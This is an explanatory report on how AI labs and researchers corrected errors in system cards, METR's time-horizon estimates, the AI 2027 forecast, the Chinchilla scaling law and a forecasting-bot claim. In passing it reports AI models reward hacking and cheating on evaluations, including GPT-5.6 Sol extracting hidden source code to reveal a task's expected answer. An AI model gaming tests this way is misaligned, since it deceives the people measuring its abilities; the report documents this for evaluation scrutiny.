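Anthropic called both changes clarifications, but the second could change a reader's interpretation, which makes it substantive by the definition Bianchi and colleagues used for papers. Someone who believed the whole monitoring system had survived an attack would have more confidence in it than the test justified.

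The remaining entry corrects a misstated commitment. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The Opus 4.6 card restated this as covering "all future models" that exceed them. Five days later, Anthropic added the word "frontier" so that the card would "accurately mirror" the original commitment. It did not restore "clearly", so the corrected commitment is still slightly broader than the original.

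### A misattributed quotation and two puzzling charts

Besides scores, the Mythos Preview card contains qualitative evidence, including examples of the model's writing that staff found striking. One of these quotations came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed it the day after publication. The mistake probably affected no score, but the quotation was meant to show readers what the new model was like.

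On the same day, the company corrected its account of an assessment by Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. The card hadn't reflected the latest version of Eleos's report. The changelog doesn't list which findings changed, so readers can't tell from it whether the new version was more or less favourable to Anthropic.

Neither correction concerned the plot labelled "Dishonesty rate", on which Mythos Preview scored highest, at 80.0%. The reader who raised the problem on the forum LessWrong also pointed to a second plot, which appeared to show that Mythos Preview hallucinated more than the other models. Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged both plots, starting with the dishonesty plot, when the reader uploaded the card and asked it to find issues in the plots.

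There is good reason to think the labels were reversed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page on a third-party wiki about the card, treats the 80.0% as an honesty rate, up from 76.0% for Opus 4.6. It also describes the hallucination plot as showing how often models avoid hallucinating. On that reading, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating in 84.8% of the tests where it lacked a tool it needed, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Reversed labels would also fit the card's overall finding that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, whereas the labels as printed would make it the worst of the group on both measures.

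It is less clear whether Anthropic fixed the labels. The changelog in the April 9 copy doesn't mention them. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on another third-party wiki, dates further corrections to April 14 but doesn't list them. That update could plausibly have fixed the labels, but confirming this would require a copy of the card from after April 14.

### OpenAI's launch charts

The best-known chart errors from another lab appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch in August 2025. The deception slide showed both the wrong number and the wrong bar height for GPT-5. It gave the model's rate on that test as 50.0%, about three times the correct figure of 16.5% in OpenAI's launch post.

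The deception slide and the Mythos Preview plots each made the new model look worse than it was. A company trying to mislead people probably wouldn't make mistakes like these, so haste is a better explanation. Haste also fits Sam Altman's account that staff had botched the charts overnight.

The corrections to the GPT-5 charts and the later GPT-6 Astra announcement changed launch material, so they are not directly comparable to corrections in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's record is also not evidence of how Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta correct their cards. A lab with no changelog may still have edited its cards, so a fair comparison would need several dated copies of similar documents from each company.

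### Old copies at separate addresses

Anthropic appears to publish each corrected version of a card as a new file with its own web address, so the versions it replaces can remain available. For example, the changelog in the June 13 copy of the Fable 5 card stops at June 11, and the summary still describes alignment risk as low. In a February 11 copy of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had not yet lowered the scores for cheating. The first version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has no changelog.

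Comparing old copies of a system card makes it easier to find edits that the changelog doesn't record. The executive summaries in the June and July copies of the Fable 5 card differ only in the change from "low" to "very low", which the changelog records. The abstracts in the February and March copies of the Opus 4.6 card are identical. These are the parts that people are most likely to read, but the hundreds of other pages weren't compared and could contain unrecorded changes.

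Someone who opens an old copy of a system card gets no warning that a newer one exists, and even Anthropic's own links can lead to an old copy. The Opus 4.1 addendum came out four weeks before Anthropic corrected the reward-hacking figures in the Claude 4 card, and it links to that card at two different addresses. If the files at those addresses haven't changed, both links lead to the wrong figures.

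Old numbers can also reappear in new documents. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* reproduces a table from the Mythos Preview card in which Opus 4.6 scores 53.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Anthropic had lowered that score to 53.0% seven weeks before the card came out. If the wiki copied the table correctly, Anthropic either reran the test or reused its outdated figure. A tenth of a point hardly matters, but a larger error could spread in the same way.

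### More mistakes or more openness?

Anthropic's record gives some support to both explanations for a long changelog, frequent mistakes and unusual openness.

More checking before release could have caught several of these mistakes. Someone comparing the Fable 5 summary with Section 2.4 would have noticed that the risk ratings differed, and checking a quotation against its source takes minutes. Anthropic corrected many errors within a few days, which suggests they weren't hard to find once people looked.

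The evidence for openness is stronger. Anthropic lists corrections as small as a doubled word, which few readers would have noticed were missing from the list. It also lists corrections that make its models look worse. The reward-hacking correction nearly quadrupled the reported rate for Opus 4, and all four corrections to benchmark scores in the Opus 4.6 card lowered the model's result. Three of those four are weaker evidence because they came from a search for undetected cheating, which can only lower a score.

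The number of changelog entries is a poor guide to the number of errors, even within one company. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 cards 12 days apart, and both run to hundreds of pages, but the Opus 4.8 changelog has one entry and the Fable 5 changelog has 13. The age of the copies doesn't explain this, since all 13 Fable 5 entries appeared within 16 days. Much of the gap comes from what Anthropic chose to include. Eight of the 13 entries are formatting fixes, additions or updates, and four of those eight reflect a change to the model's safeguards after release.

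Changelogs also don't cover every error. The wrong caption in the Opus 4.1 addendum and the apparently wrong section number in the Fable 5 changelog were still in the copies from November 2025 and July 2026. Neither is serious, but readers can see both without access to Anthropic's data.

Of the 21 changelog entries that changed a number, figure, description or conclusion, about 15 make clear both the original content and what replaced it. The others are vaguer. For example, one Fable 5 entry records only "a minor error" in the description of a figure's results, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgment that it was minor.

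The entries contain even less about how the errors were found. Only the Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp entries explain what led to the correction, and none of the 44 entries credits an outside reader with finding a mistake.

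## How did a modelling mistake change METR's time-horizon estimates?

Few of Anthropic's changelog entries explain how a mistake arose. METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, gave a fuller account of an error in its best-known measurement. It corrected the error in March 2026 and then published the faulty formula, so anyone can work out what went wrong.

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. If a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster. METR's chart shows these horizons doubling every few months. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI development, and the campaign's supporters include the computer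 scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It uses estimates for the rest. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail.

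Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They assumed that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and the logarithms are natural ones. The other two numbers, h and β, are fitted separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same two numbers:

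80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Lowering β to 0.5 flattens the curve and makes the 80% horizon a sixteenth of the 50% horizon.

METR meant to fit the curve by choosing the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Statisticians call this maximising the likelihood, and in practice they maximise its logarithm.

### The penalty that flattened the curves

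Until March 3, 2026, METR's code did something slightly different. In a note published on March 20, METR explained that the code had been choosing the values that maximised this quantity:

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

The subtracted term penalises steep slopes. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a standard way to stop a curve from fitting noise in sparse data by pulling it towards a sensible default. The default here was a slope of zero, which would mean that a model was as likely to finish a 20-hour task as a one-second task. The note's author concedes that pulling slopes towards zero "was not well motivated".

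C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty. METR's fix raised C from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes its effect negligible.

A hypothetical example shows how a slightly flatter curve distorts both horizons. Suppose the test results fix a model's success rate at 70% on three-hour tasks:

| Slope (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.3 hours | 73 minutes |
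| 0.55 | 14.0 hours | 68 minutes |

The curve has to stay close to the results where most of the tasks are. A strong model passes most tasks, so its 50% point lies among the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most tasks, so its 50% point lies among the shortest ones, and flattening the curve shortens its 50% horizon. The estimates for models in between changed less.

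The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR, and generally raised 80% horizons. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, was 11 hours 59 minutes. The uncorrected estimate is usually quoted as about 14.5 hours, which would make the drop about 17%.

METR's use of a penalty counts as an error because the formula it gave for its horizons didn't include one, and anyone can check whether code matches its description. METR also called it a mistake. If the formula had included the penalty, using it could have been a legitimate choice of method.

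### Nearly a year in public code

The penalty probably dates from the paper's first version, in March 2025. A later revision, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a test in which the researchers varied a "regularization parameter" between 0.01 and 0.2. If that parameter is the inverse of C, as is common, the faulty setting of C = 10 corresponds to 0.1, near the middle of the range.

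METR's researchers knew about the penalty and had checked whether it affected their estimates of how fast horizons were growing and when AI might manage month-long tasks. They found that the setting made little difference to either, but that test couldn't show whether a particular model's horizon was too long. The best model in that revision had a horizon of 110 minutes, well within the range of the tasks. The distortion became noticeable later, when models began to pass most of the longest tasks in the suite.

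It isn't clear who found the mistake. METR doesn't name anyone in its update list, note or progress report. Its *Notes* page credits the note to Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organisation. Barry had built an alternative version of the time-horizon model by about December 2025, and could plausibly have found the mistake by comparing the two versions.

METR announced the correction in several places. The update list on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that hosts the chart, has a one-line entry for March 3: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The entry doesn't give the size or direction of the change, so someone who read only the update list wouldn't have learned that the strongest models had been scoring too high. Barry supplied both details in a note 17 days later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions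 "a modelling error correction" at the end of a list of other work and links to a thread on X.

METR had corrected a smaller error in a similar way the previous August. Its *Research Update* described an experiment in which code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed automated tests on 38% of attempts. When researchers reviewed 15 submissions by hand, however, they judged that none was ready to use as it stood. The original chart gave this 0% success rate a confidence interval of [0, 0], which would mean that the true rate was certain to be zero. But 15 failures out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

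METR replaced the chart on August 13, 2025, apparently a day after publishing the post. In the changelog, METR mainly explained that the new diagram gave more detail about the evidence. It mentioned the wrong interval only in the last sentence, but it described the error and linked to the original chart.

### Did open code help?

METR published its analysis code with the first version of the paper, so for most of a year any outsider could have read the line that set the penalty. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who had written tasks for one of the test sets, rebuilt the analysis and reproduced its main results. But the main result was the trend, which barely depends on the penalty, so reproducing it was unlikely to expose the problem.

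Mistakes can also spread through open data. In a LessWrong discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant ran a regression on METR's official β values, taken from its public files. The penalty had distorted those values more directly than any others.

Openness was more clearly useful after the correction. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted the public results for 26 AI models with several alternative curves, which let them propose improvements as well as raise objections. Outsiders still can't check everything, because only about 15% of the tasks are public and the public files give one average human time per task instead of the individual times. METR keeps the other tasks private so that AI models don't train on them. A scoring error in a private task would be very hard for anyone outside METR to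 find.

### The mistake beside other uncertainties

Several defensible choices change the results by more than the 20% error did. Most of the figures below come from Barry's note, and the last row comes from METR's evaluation of a later model.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
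| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Counting cheating as success | From 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The choice of curve matters because AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting them flattens the curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon just as the penalty did. Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better.

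Barry also tested how well different curves predicted results they hadn't been fitted to, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI models did best. When Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, the shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This is good evidence for changing the method, but METR's choice wasn't an error, because both approaches are reasonable ways to summarise the same data and METR has stated which one it uses.

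Errors in the task lengths may be a bigger problem. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, or a factor of four where METR had to estimate the time. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high. One correction for this cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, but Barry warns against relying on that figure because the correction extrapolates beyond the data.

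The estimates also depend on the mix of tasks. When Barry excluded the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. It might have seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised the machine-learning ones. Barry thinks that a few tasks can change a result substantially, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

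### Flawed tasks and cheating

METR had already changed its tasks in January 2026, when it introduced a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take a human, and 13 got both. METR said the removed and updated tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack or had scoring errors.

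A scoring error has a definite correction, as do many wrong items in other benchmarks, but whether a task's description is confusing is more a matter of judgement. METR didn't report how many of the 68 removed or updated tasks had each problem, so the share that contained a real error is unknown.

The revision changed some estimates much more than the penalty did. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. These changes reflect the new tasks and random variation as well as the repairs. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means growth is about 26% faster. METR described progress as 20% more rapid, but that is roughly the reduction in doubling time.

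The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Human workers had been timed on only five of the 31. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

A month later, how METR treated cheating mattered more than any of these choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

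METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The code may have been correct in every case. The estimates differ because it is unclear how to interpret a test score when the model has broken the rules, and because there were too few long tasks that the model attempted without cheating.

### The critics and METR's replies

Nguyen and Fithian list several earlier critics, including Witkin, Lewis and Moss. Two critiques on LessWrong show the difference between objecting to a method and alleging an error.

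*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. It argues that nobody should base forecasts, or comparisons between companies, on so few tasks. The count came from METR's own published data, and the author credits METR for its transparency. The objection concerns how much people can conclude from the results, so METR had nothing to correct.

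METR largely agreed with this kind of criticism. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that the small number of tasks had been fine at first but was becoming a problem. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether one model scored 10% or 20% above another. By that standard, even the March correction was too small to matter when comparing two models. Kwa still defended the long-run trend, which depends on horizons ranging from seconds to hours.

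The other critique, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, objects to METR's method and also alleges an error. Its author fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave different forecasts. The average forecast for AI reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with accelerating growth. Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. The author added the older data and found that the conclusions hardly changed. No calculation on the existing data can settle this disagreement about how to extrapolate.

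The author claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR calculated them for tasks of average difficulty rather than tasks chosen at random. A model might solve a task of average difficulty 80% of the time and still do much worse on a random task of the same length, because some tasks of that length are far harder than others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while the author's figure for a random task was less than one minute.

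Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to every task of a given length, hard or easy, so its figure is closer to the one for a random task. The critic conceded having described METR's method wrongly, but did not concede that METR's figure was right. Barry agreed that the random-task figure is the right target. But Barry's own model produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the critic's were far shorter than METR's. Barry suspected that the critic had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty.

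The penalty that METR removed in March had been making its 80% horizons too short, not too long as the critic had alleged. The allegation was therefore wrong as first stated, but the correct 80% horizon remains uncertain.

Kwa had also written that a more flexible curve would be better than the two-number logistic one, but that METR had too few tasks to fit it and wanted a method that was easy to understand. Nguyen and Fithian got around the shortage of tasks by fitting one flexible curve shared by all the AI models, which predicted unseen results better than METR's approach. They also found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while longer tasks become steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute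 the exponential growth in METR's chart.

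## Which other well-known safety results turned out to contain errors?

Other forecasters build on METR's time horizons, and their best-known forecast also had errors. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks. The group also published a timelines model, about 300 lines of code, to explain why it considered 2027 plausible.

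The model predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts with METR's 80% time horizon at 15 minutes and doubles it every 4.5 months. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic assumed a month and a half. The model then moves the date earlier, because better AI should speed up AI research.

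### A model that failed when run backwards

That June, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reported a problem with this last step. Its author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, had read the code as well as the write-up.

The model multiplies the normal pace of software research by a factor that starts at about 1.1, meaning AI tools already make research about 10% faster, and rises as AI approaches the superhuman coder. The forecasters had only run this calculation forwards. When titotal ran it backwards to 2022, a check called backcasting, the factor fell well below 1, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The model implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made progress only 3–30% faster.

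When Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo first replied, they had not yet looked closely at this part of the critique. Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project's fuller *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributed the poor backcast largely to a bug in the code that filled in the values between the present and the superhuman coder. Fixing the bug alone made the median arrival date nine months later. The group acknowledged it hadn't checked the model against past data before publishing it.

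The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under its advertised error bounty. The group then acted on all the points they had raised and made a few smaller changes of its own. Together, these revisions moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Only the nine months can be attributed to a clear error, since the rest of the shift includes what the group called areas for improvement.

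The group accepted that the model had "a few outright errors" but not that it was bad, because a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is still substantial. It also mentioned a mistake in Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an older forecast that had inspired much of its own. Fixing some badly wrong parameters in that model would apparently bring its median date for transformative AI forward from around 2040 to around 2030. This is a second-hand account of someone else's model, so it is weaker evidence than the group's admission about its own code. If the account is right, the error was larger than the one in AI 2027 and made the forecast date too late instead of too early.

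### The argument over the curve

Much of the critique concerns a choice of method. In one scenario, which Lifland gave a 45% probability, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the forecasting model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal recounts that a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

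The code was meant to do this, although it looks absurd. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so the horizon must reach infinity in a finite time if such an AI is ever built. The group now thinks it should have given this kind of curve more weight. *A deep critique* counters with two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, one predicting an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces many of the disagreements to how closely a forecast's calculations and graphs should match past data, and that question has no checkable answer.

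One of the arguments for the curve did contain a reasoning error. The forecasters had noted that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, and took this as a sign of accelerating progress. Suppose a company releases two models 24 months apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second after only one month. The company finished them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

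### A graph that didn't come from the model

The AI 2027 website illustrated its forecast with METR's data points and a steeply rising curve. titotal found several problems with it:

- The graph put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.
- The caption gave the reduction in each doubling as 15%, but the model used 10%.
- The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and including them makes the curve fit worse.

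The first two are reporting errors, and the third is closer to a judgement call. The group dropped GPT-3, which had a two-second horizon, because it considered horizons that short not meaningful, though it kept GPT-3.5, which had an eight-second horizon.

A more serious problem was that the curve was drawn by hand, and no version of the forecasting model had produced it. Lifland said it was meant only to give a rough sense of the forecast. But Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, had called the graph "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo had presented a new AI model's score as consistent with the forecast because it fell near the curve. Since the curve didn't come from the forecasting model, that score was no evidence for the model. Lifland then plotted real simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the published graph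 wasn't representative.

The graphs were corrected piecemeal. Alexander had posted one that mislabelled 50% horizons as 80% horizons, and fixed it when titotal pointed out the error. Later versions of the main graph had the right value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and restored the missing models, but the uncorrected version was still on the AI 2027 website when the critique appeared.

### A calculation that the simulation never used

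The forecasters preferred the second version of their model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which predicted with 80% confidence that AI would match the best human on these tasks between early 2026 and early 2027. Readers would reasonably have assumed that the simulation used this result.

It didn't. The code contains nothing that calculates a date from RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates instead:

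| Source of the estimate | 80% range for matching the best human |
|---|---|
| Curve fitted to RE-Bench scores | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" these judgements, and promised to clarify this on the website. Using judgement was a legitimate method, but the description was wrong because it made the forecast look more dependent on data than it was.

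The critique contained an error on the same point. titotal originally called the mismatch a falsehood, partly because the write-up seemed to omit the hand-entered dates, which were actually in a table in another section. In a marked edit to the critique, titotal has since explained the mistake, apologised and withdrawn the word "falsehood", but maintains that the write-up was misleading.

The AI Futures Project put an updated model on its website on June 8, eleven days before the critique, without announcing it. Lifland later apologised for not disclosing the change.

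### What happened to the forecast

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the median date for a superhuman coder about five years later than the old time-horizon version did. It would be easy to attribute all five years to the mistakes that critics had found, but the group's own breakdown gives the bug a small part:

| Reason for the later date | Approximate effect |
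|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI-assisted research | 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The five-year difference in the first row has two causes. The old model assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, which its authors hadn't realised. It also overestimated how much AI would help with research before the superhuman coder arrived, and the bug explains about half of that overestimate. The bug therefore accounts for less than a year of the difference.

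The new model soon needed a correction too. On January 8, 2026, the AI Futures Project changed two of the charts in its announcement and the text beside them. In dated notes below each chart, the group wrote that it had fixed "an issue", without saying what it was, and that the forecast dates had moved slightly later.

Newspapers then misreported the revision. Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists errors in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and others. Some compared the old forecast's single most likely date with the new forecast's median, which exaggerated the change because the old median was already later than 2027. Some also attributed Lifland's settings, the default on the group's website, to Kokotajlo. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost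 all mental work) moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland attributes two of those years partly to corrections to the model. The group changed the website's default and added a paragraph to the AI 2027 foreword about how uncertain the forecast had always been.

The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone, the automation of coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have been moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the story places in March 2027 would arrive between about May and December 2027. This extrapolation is crude, but the range includes the uncorrected median of August 2027 and falls well before the corrected one of November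 2029. Fixing a bug makes a model work as intended but doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

### A scaling law with an unfinished fit

Forecasters also rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. An error in this paper could affect forecasts of how capable future systems will be, even though it isn't a safety paper.

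The paper asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a larger model and more training data. It answered the question in three ways. The first two methods agreed, but the third didn't. The third method fitted this formula to the results of training many models:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. The other five values come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, while α and β control how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, respectively.

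Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third method. They reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published formula fitted it badly, which they traced to two errors.

The first error was in the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues used an optimiser, a program that improves a fit in small steps and stops when the gains become negligible. It stopped too soon because they had expressed the quantity being minimised on an unsuitable scale. For example, if an optimiser stops when a step gains less than 0.00001, a step that reduces the total error across 400 results by 0.002 keeps it going. Averaging the error instead of adding it up shrinks that gain to 0.000005, so the optimiser stops.

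The second was a reporting error. The printed values were rounded too heavily, although the paper's source file contained more precise ones. Because α and β are exponents, even slight rounding matters. For example, rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 makes the data term about 15% larger for a model trained on a trillion tokens.

The paper's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 experiments, but the DeepMind team had probably run fewer than 500. Since an interval's width normally shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, the published intervals were at least 35 times too narrow.

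The corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, so fixing the errors strengthened the paper's main conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the results under various changes to the analysis and also supports the original advice. But the second method may have problems too. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a 2026 preprint by Czech and colleagues whose title refers to "systematic biases" in that method, which would make the agreement between the methods somewhat less reassuring.

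In scaling research, a difference in definitions can also look like an error. The Chinchilla advice conflicted with a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recounts how two teams investigated the conflict. It arose partly because Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's size without counting the parameters that convert words into numbers. Either count is valid, as long as the two aren't compared as if they were the same.

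### The disputed claim of superhuman forecasting

On September 8, 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced FiveThirtyNine, a "superhuman" forecasting bot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the probability of future events. According to Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, the bot performed better than experienced human forecasters. The Decoder reported that the developers had tested it on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found that it beat the crowd there.

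The questions were about events that had already happened, which lets researchers score a bot immediately instead of waiting months. This only works if the bot can't see the outcomes, so the developers chose questions that were resolved after GPT-4o's training data ended and limited the bot to news articles from before the outcome was known. An answer can still get through, for instance if a publisher updated an old article without changing its date.

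Even a small leak could matter when the scores are close. Suppose a bot gets 80% of questions right without help, and leaked information gives away the answers to 5% of the questions. Its measured accuracy rises to 81%:

0.95 × 80% + 5% = 81%

If the crowd's true accuracy were 80.5%, the leak would turn a narrow loss into a narrow win.

Readers on LessWrong raised this problem in the discussion under *AI forecasting bots incoming*. One asked how the developers had handled contaminated data, and another offered to bet that the bot would do worse on questions about the future. Four days after the announcement, the forecasting company FutureSearch published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which also lists leaks among its objections. Its other objections were that bots rely on poor-quality information and don't do the simple calculations that good forecasts often need. FutureSearch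 disclosed a conflict of interest.

The developers replied that they had screened for leaks more carefully than the critics assumed, and they defended the word "superhuman". The dispute remains unresolved. It is possible to check whether an article gave away the answer to a particular question, but the critics identified a way the test could go wrong without establishing how often it did. Whether beating a website's crowd makes a bot superhuman is a matter of interpretation.

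Later forecasts suggest that the claim was premature, at least by a stricter standard. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes median forecasts for when AI would pass that standard: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison. Superforecasters are harder to beat than the Metaculus crowd, so these dates don't contradict the bot's original score.

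### Comparing the cases

These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they were chosen for being well known. They also over-represent mistakes that outsiders can find. AI 2027 had public code, a huge readership and an error bounty, and the Chinchilla paper had plots detailed enough to reconstruct the data. Five of the seven rows below concern a single forecasting project or its critic, so those five aren't independent examples.

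| Case | Type of error | Who found it | Days to a public reply | Form of correction | Did the main conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 research speed-up | Code | titotal, by backcasting | Unclear; conceded later in 2025 | Revised model and a public explanation | Weakened, with the median nine months later |
| AI 2027 horizon graph | Figure and reporting | titotal, by comparing it with METR's data and the code | 0; Lifland's answers appeared in the critique | Corrected in later versions of the graph | Yes, since the model didn't use the graph |
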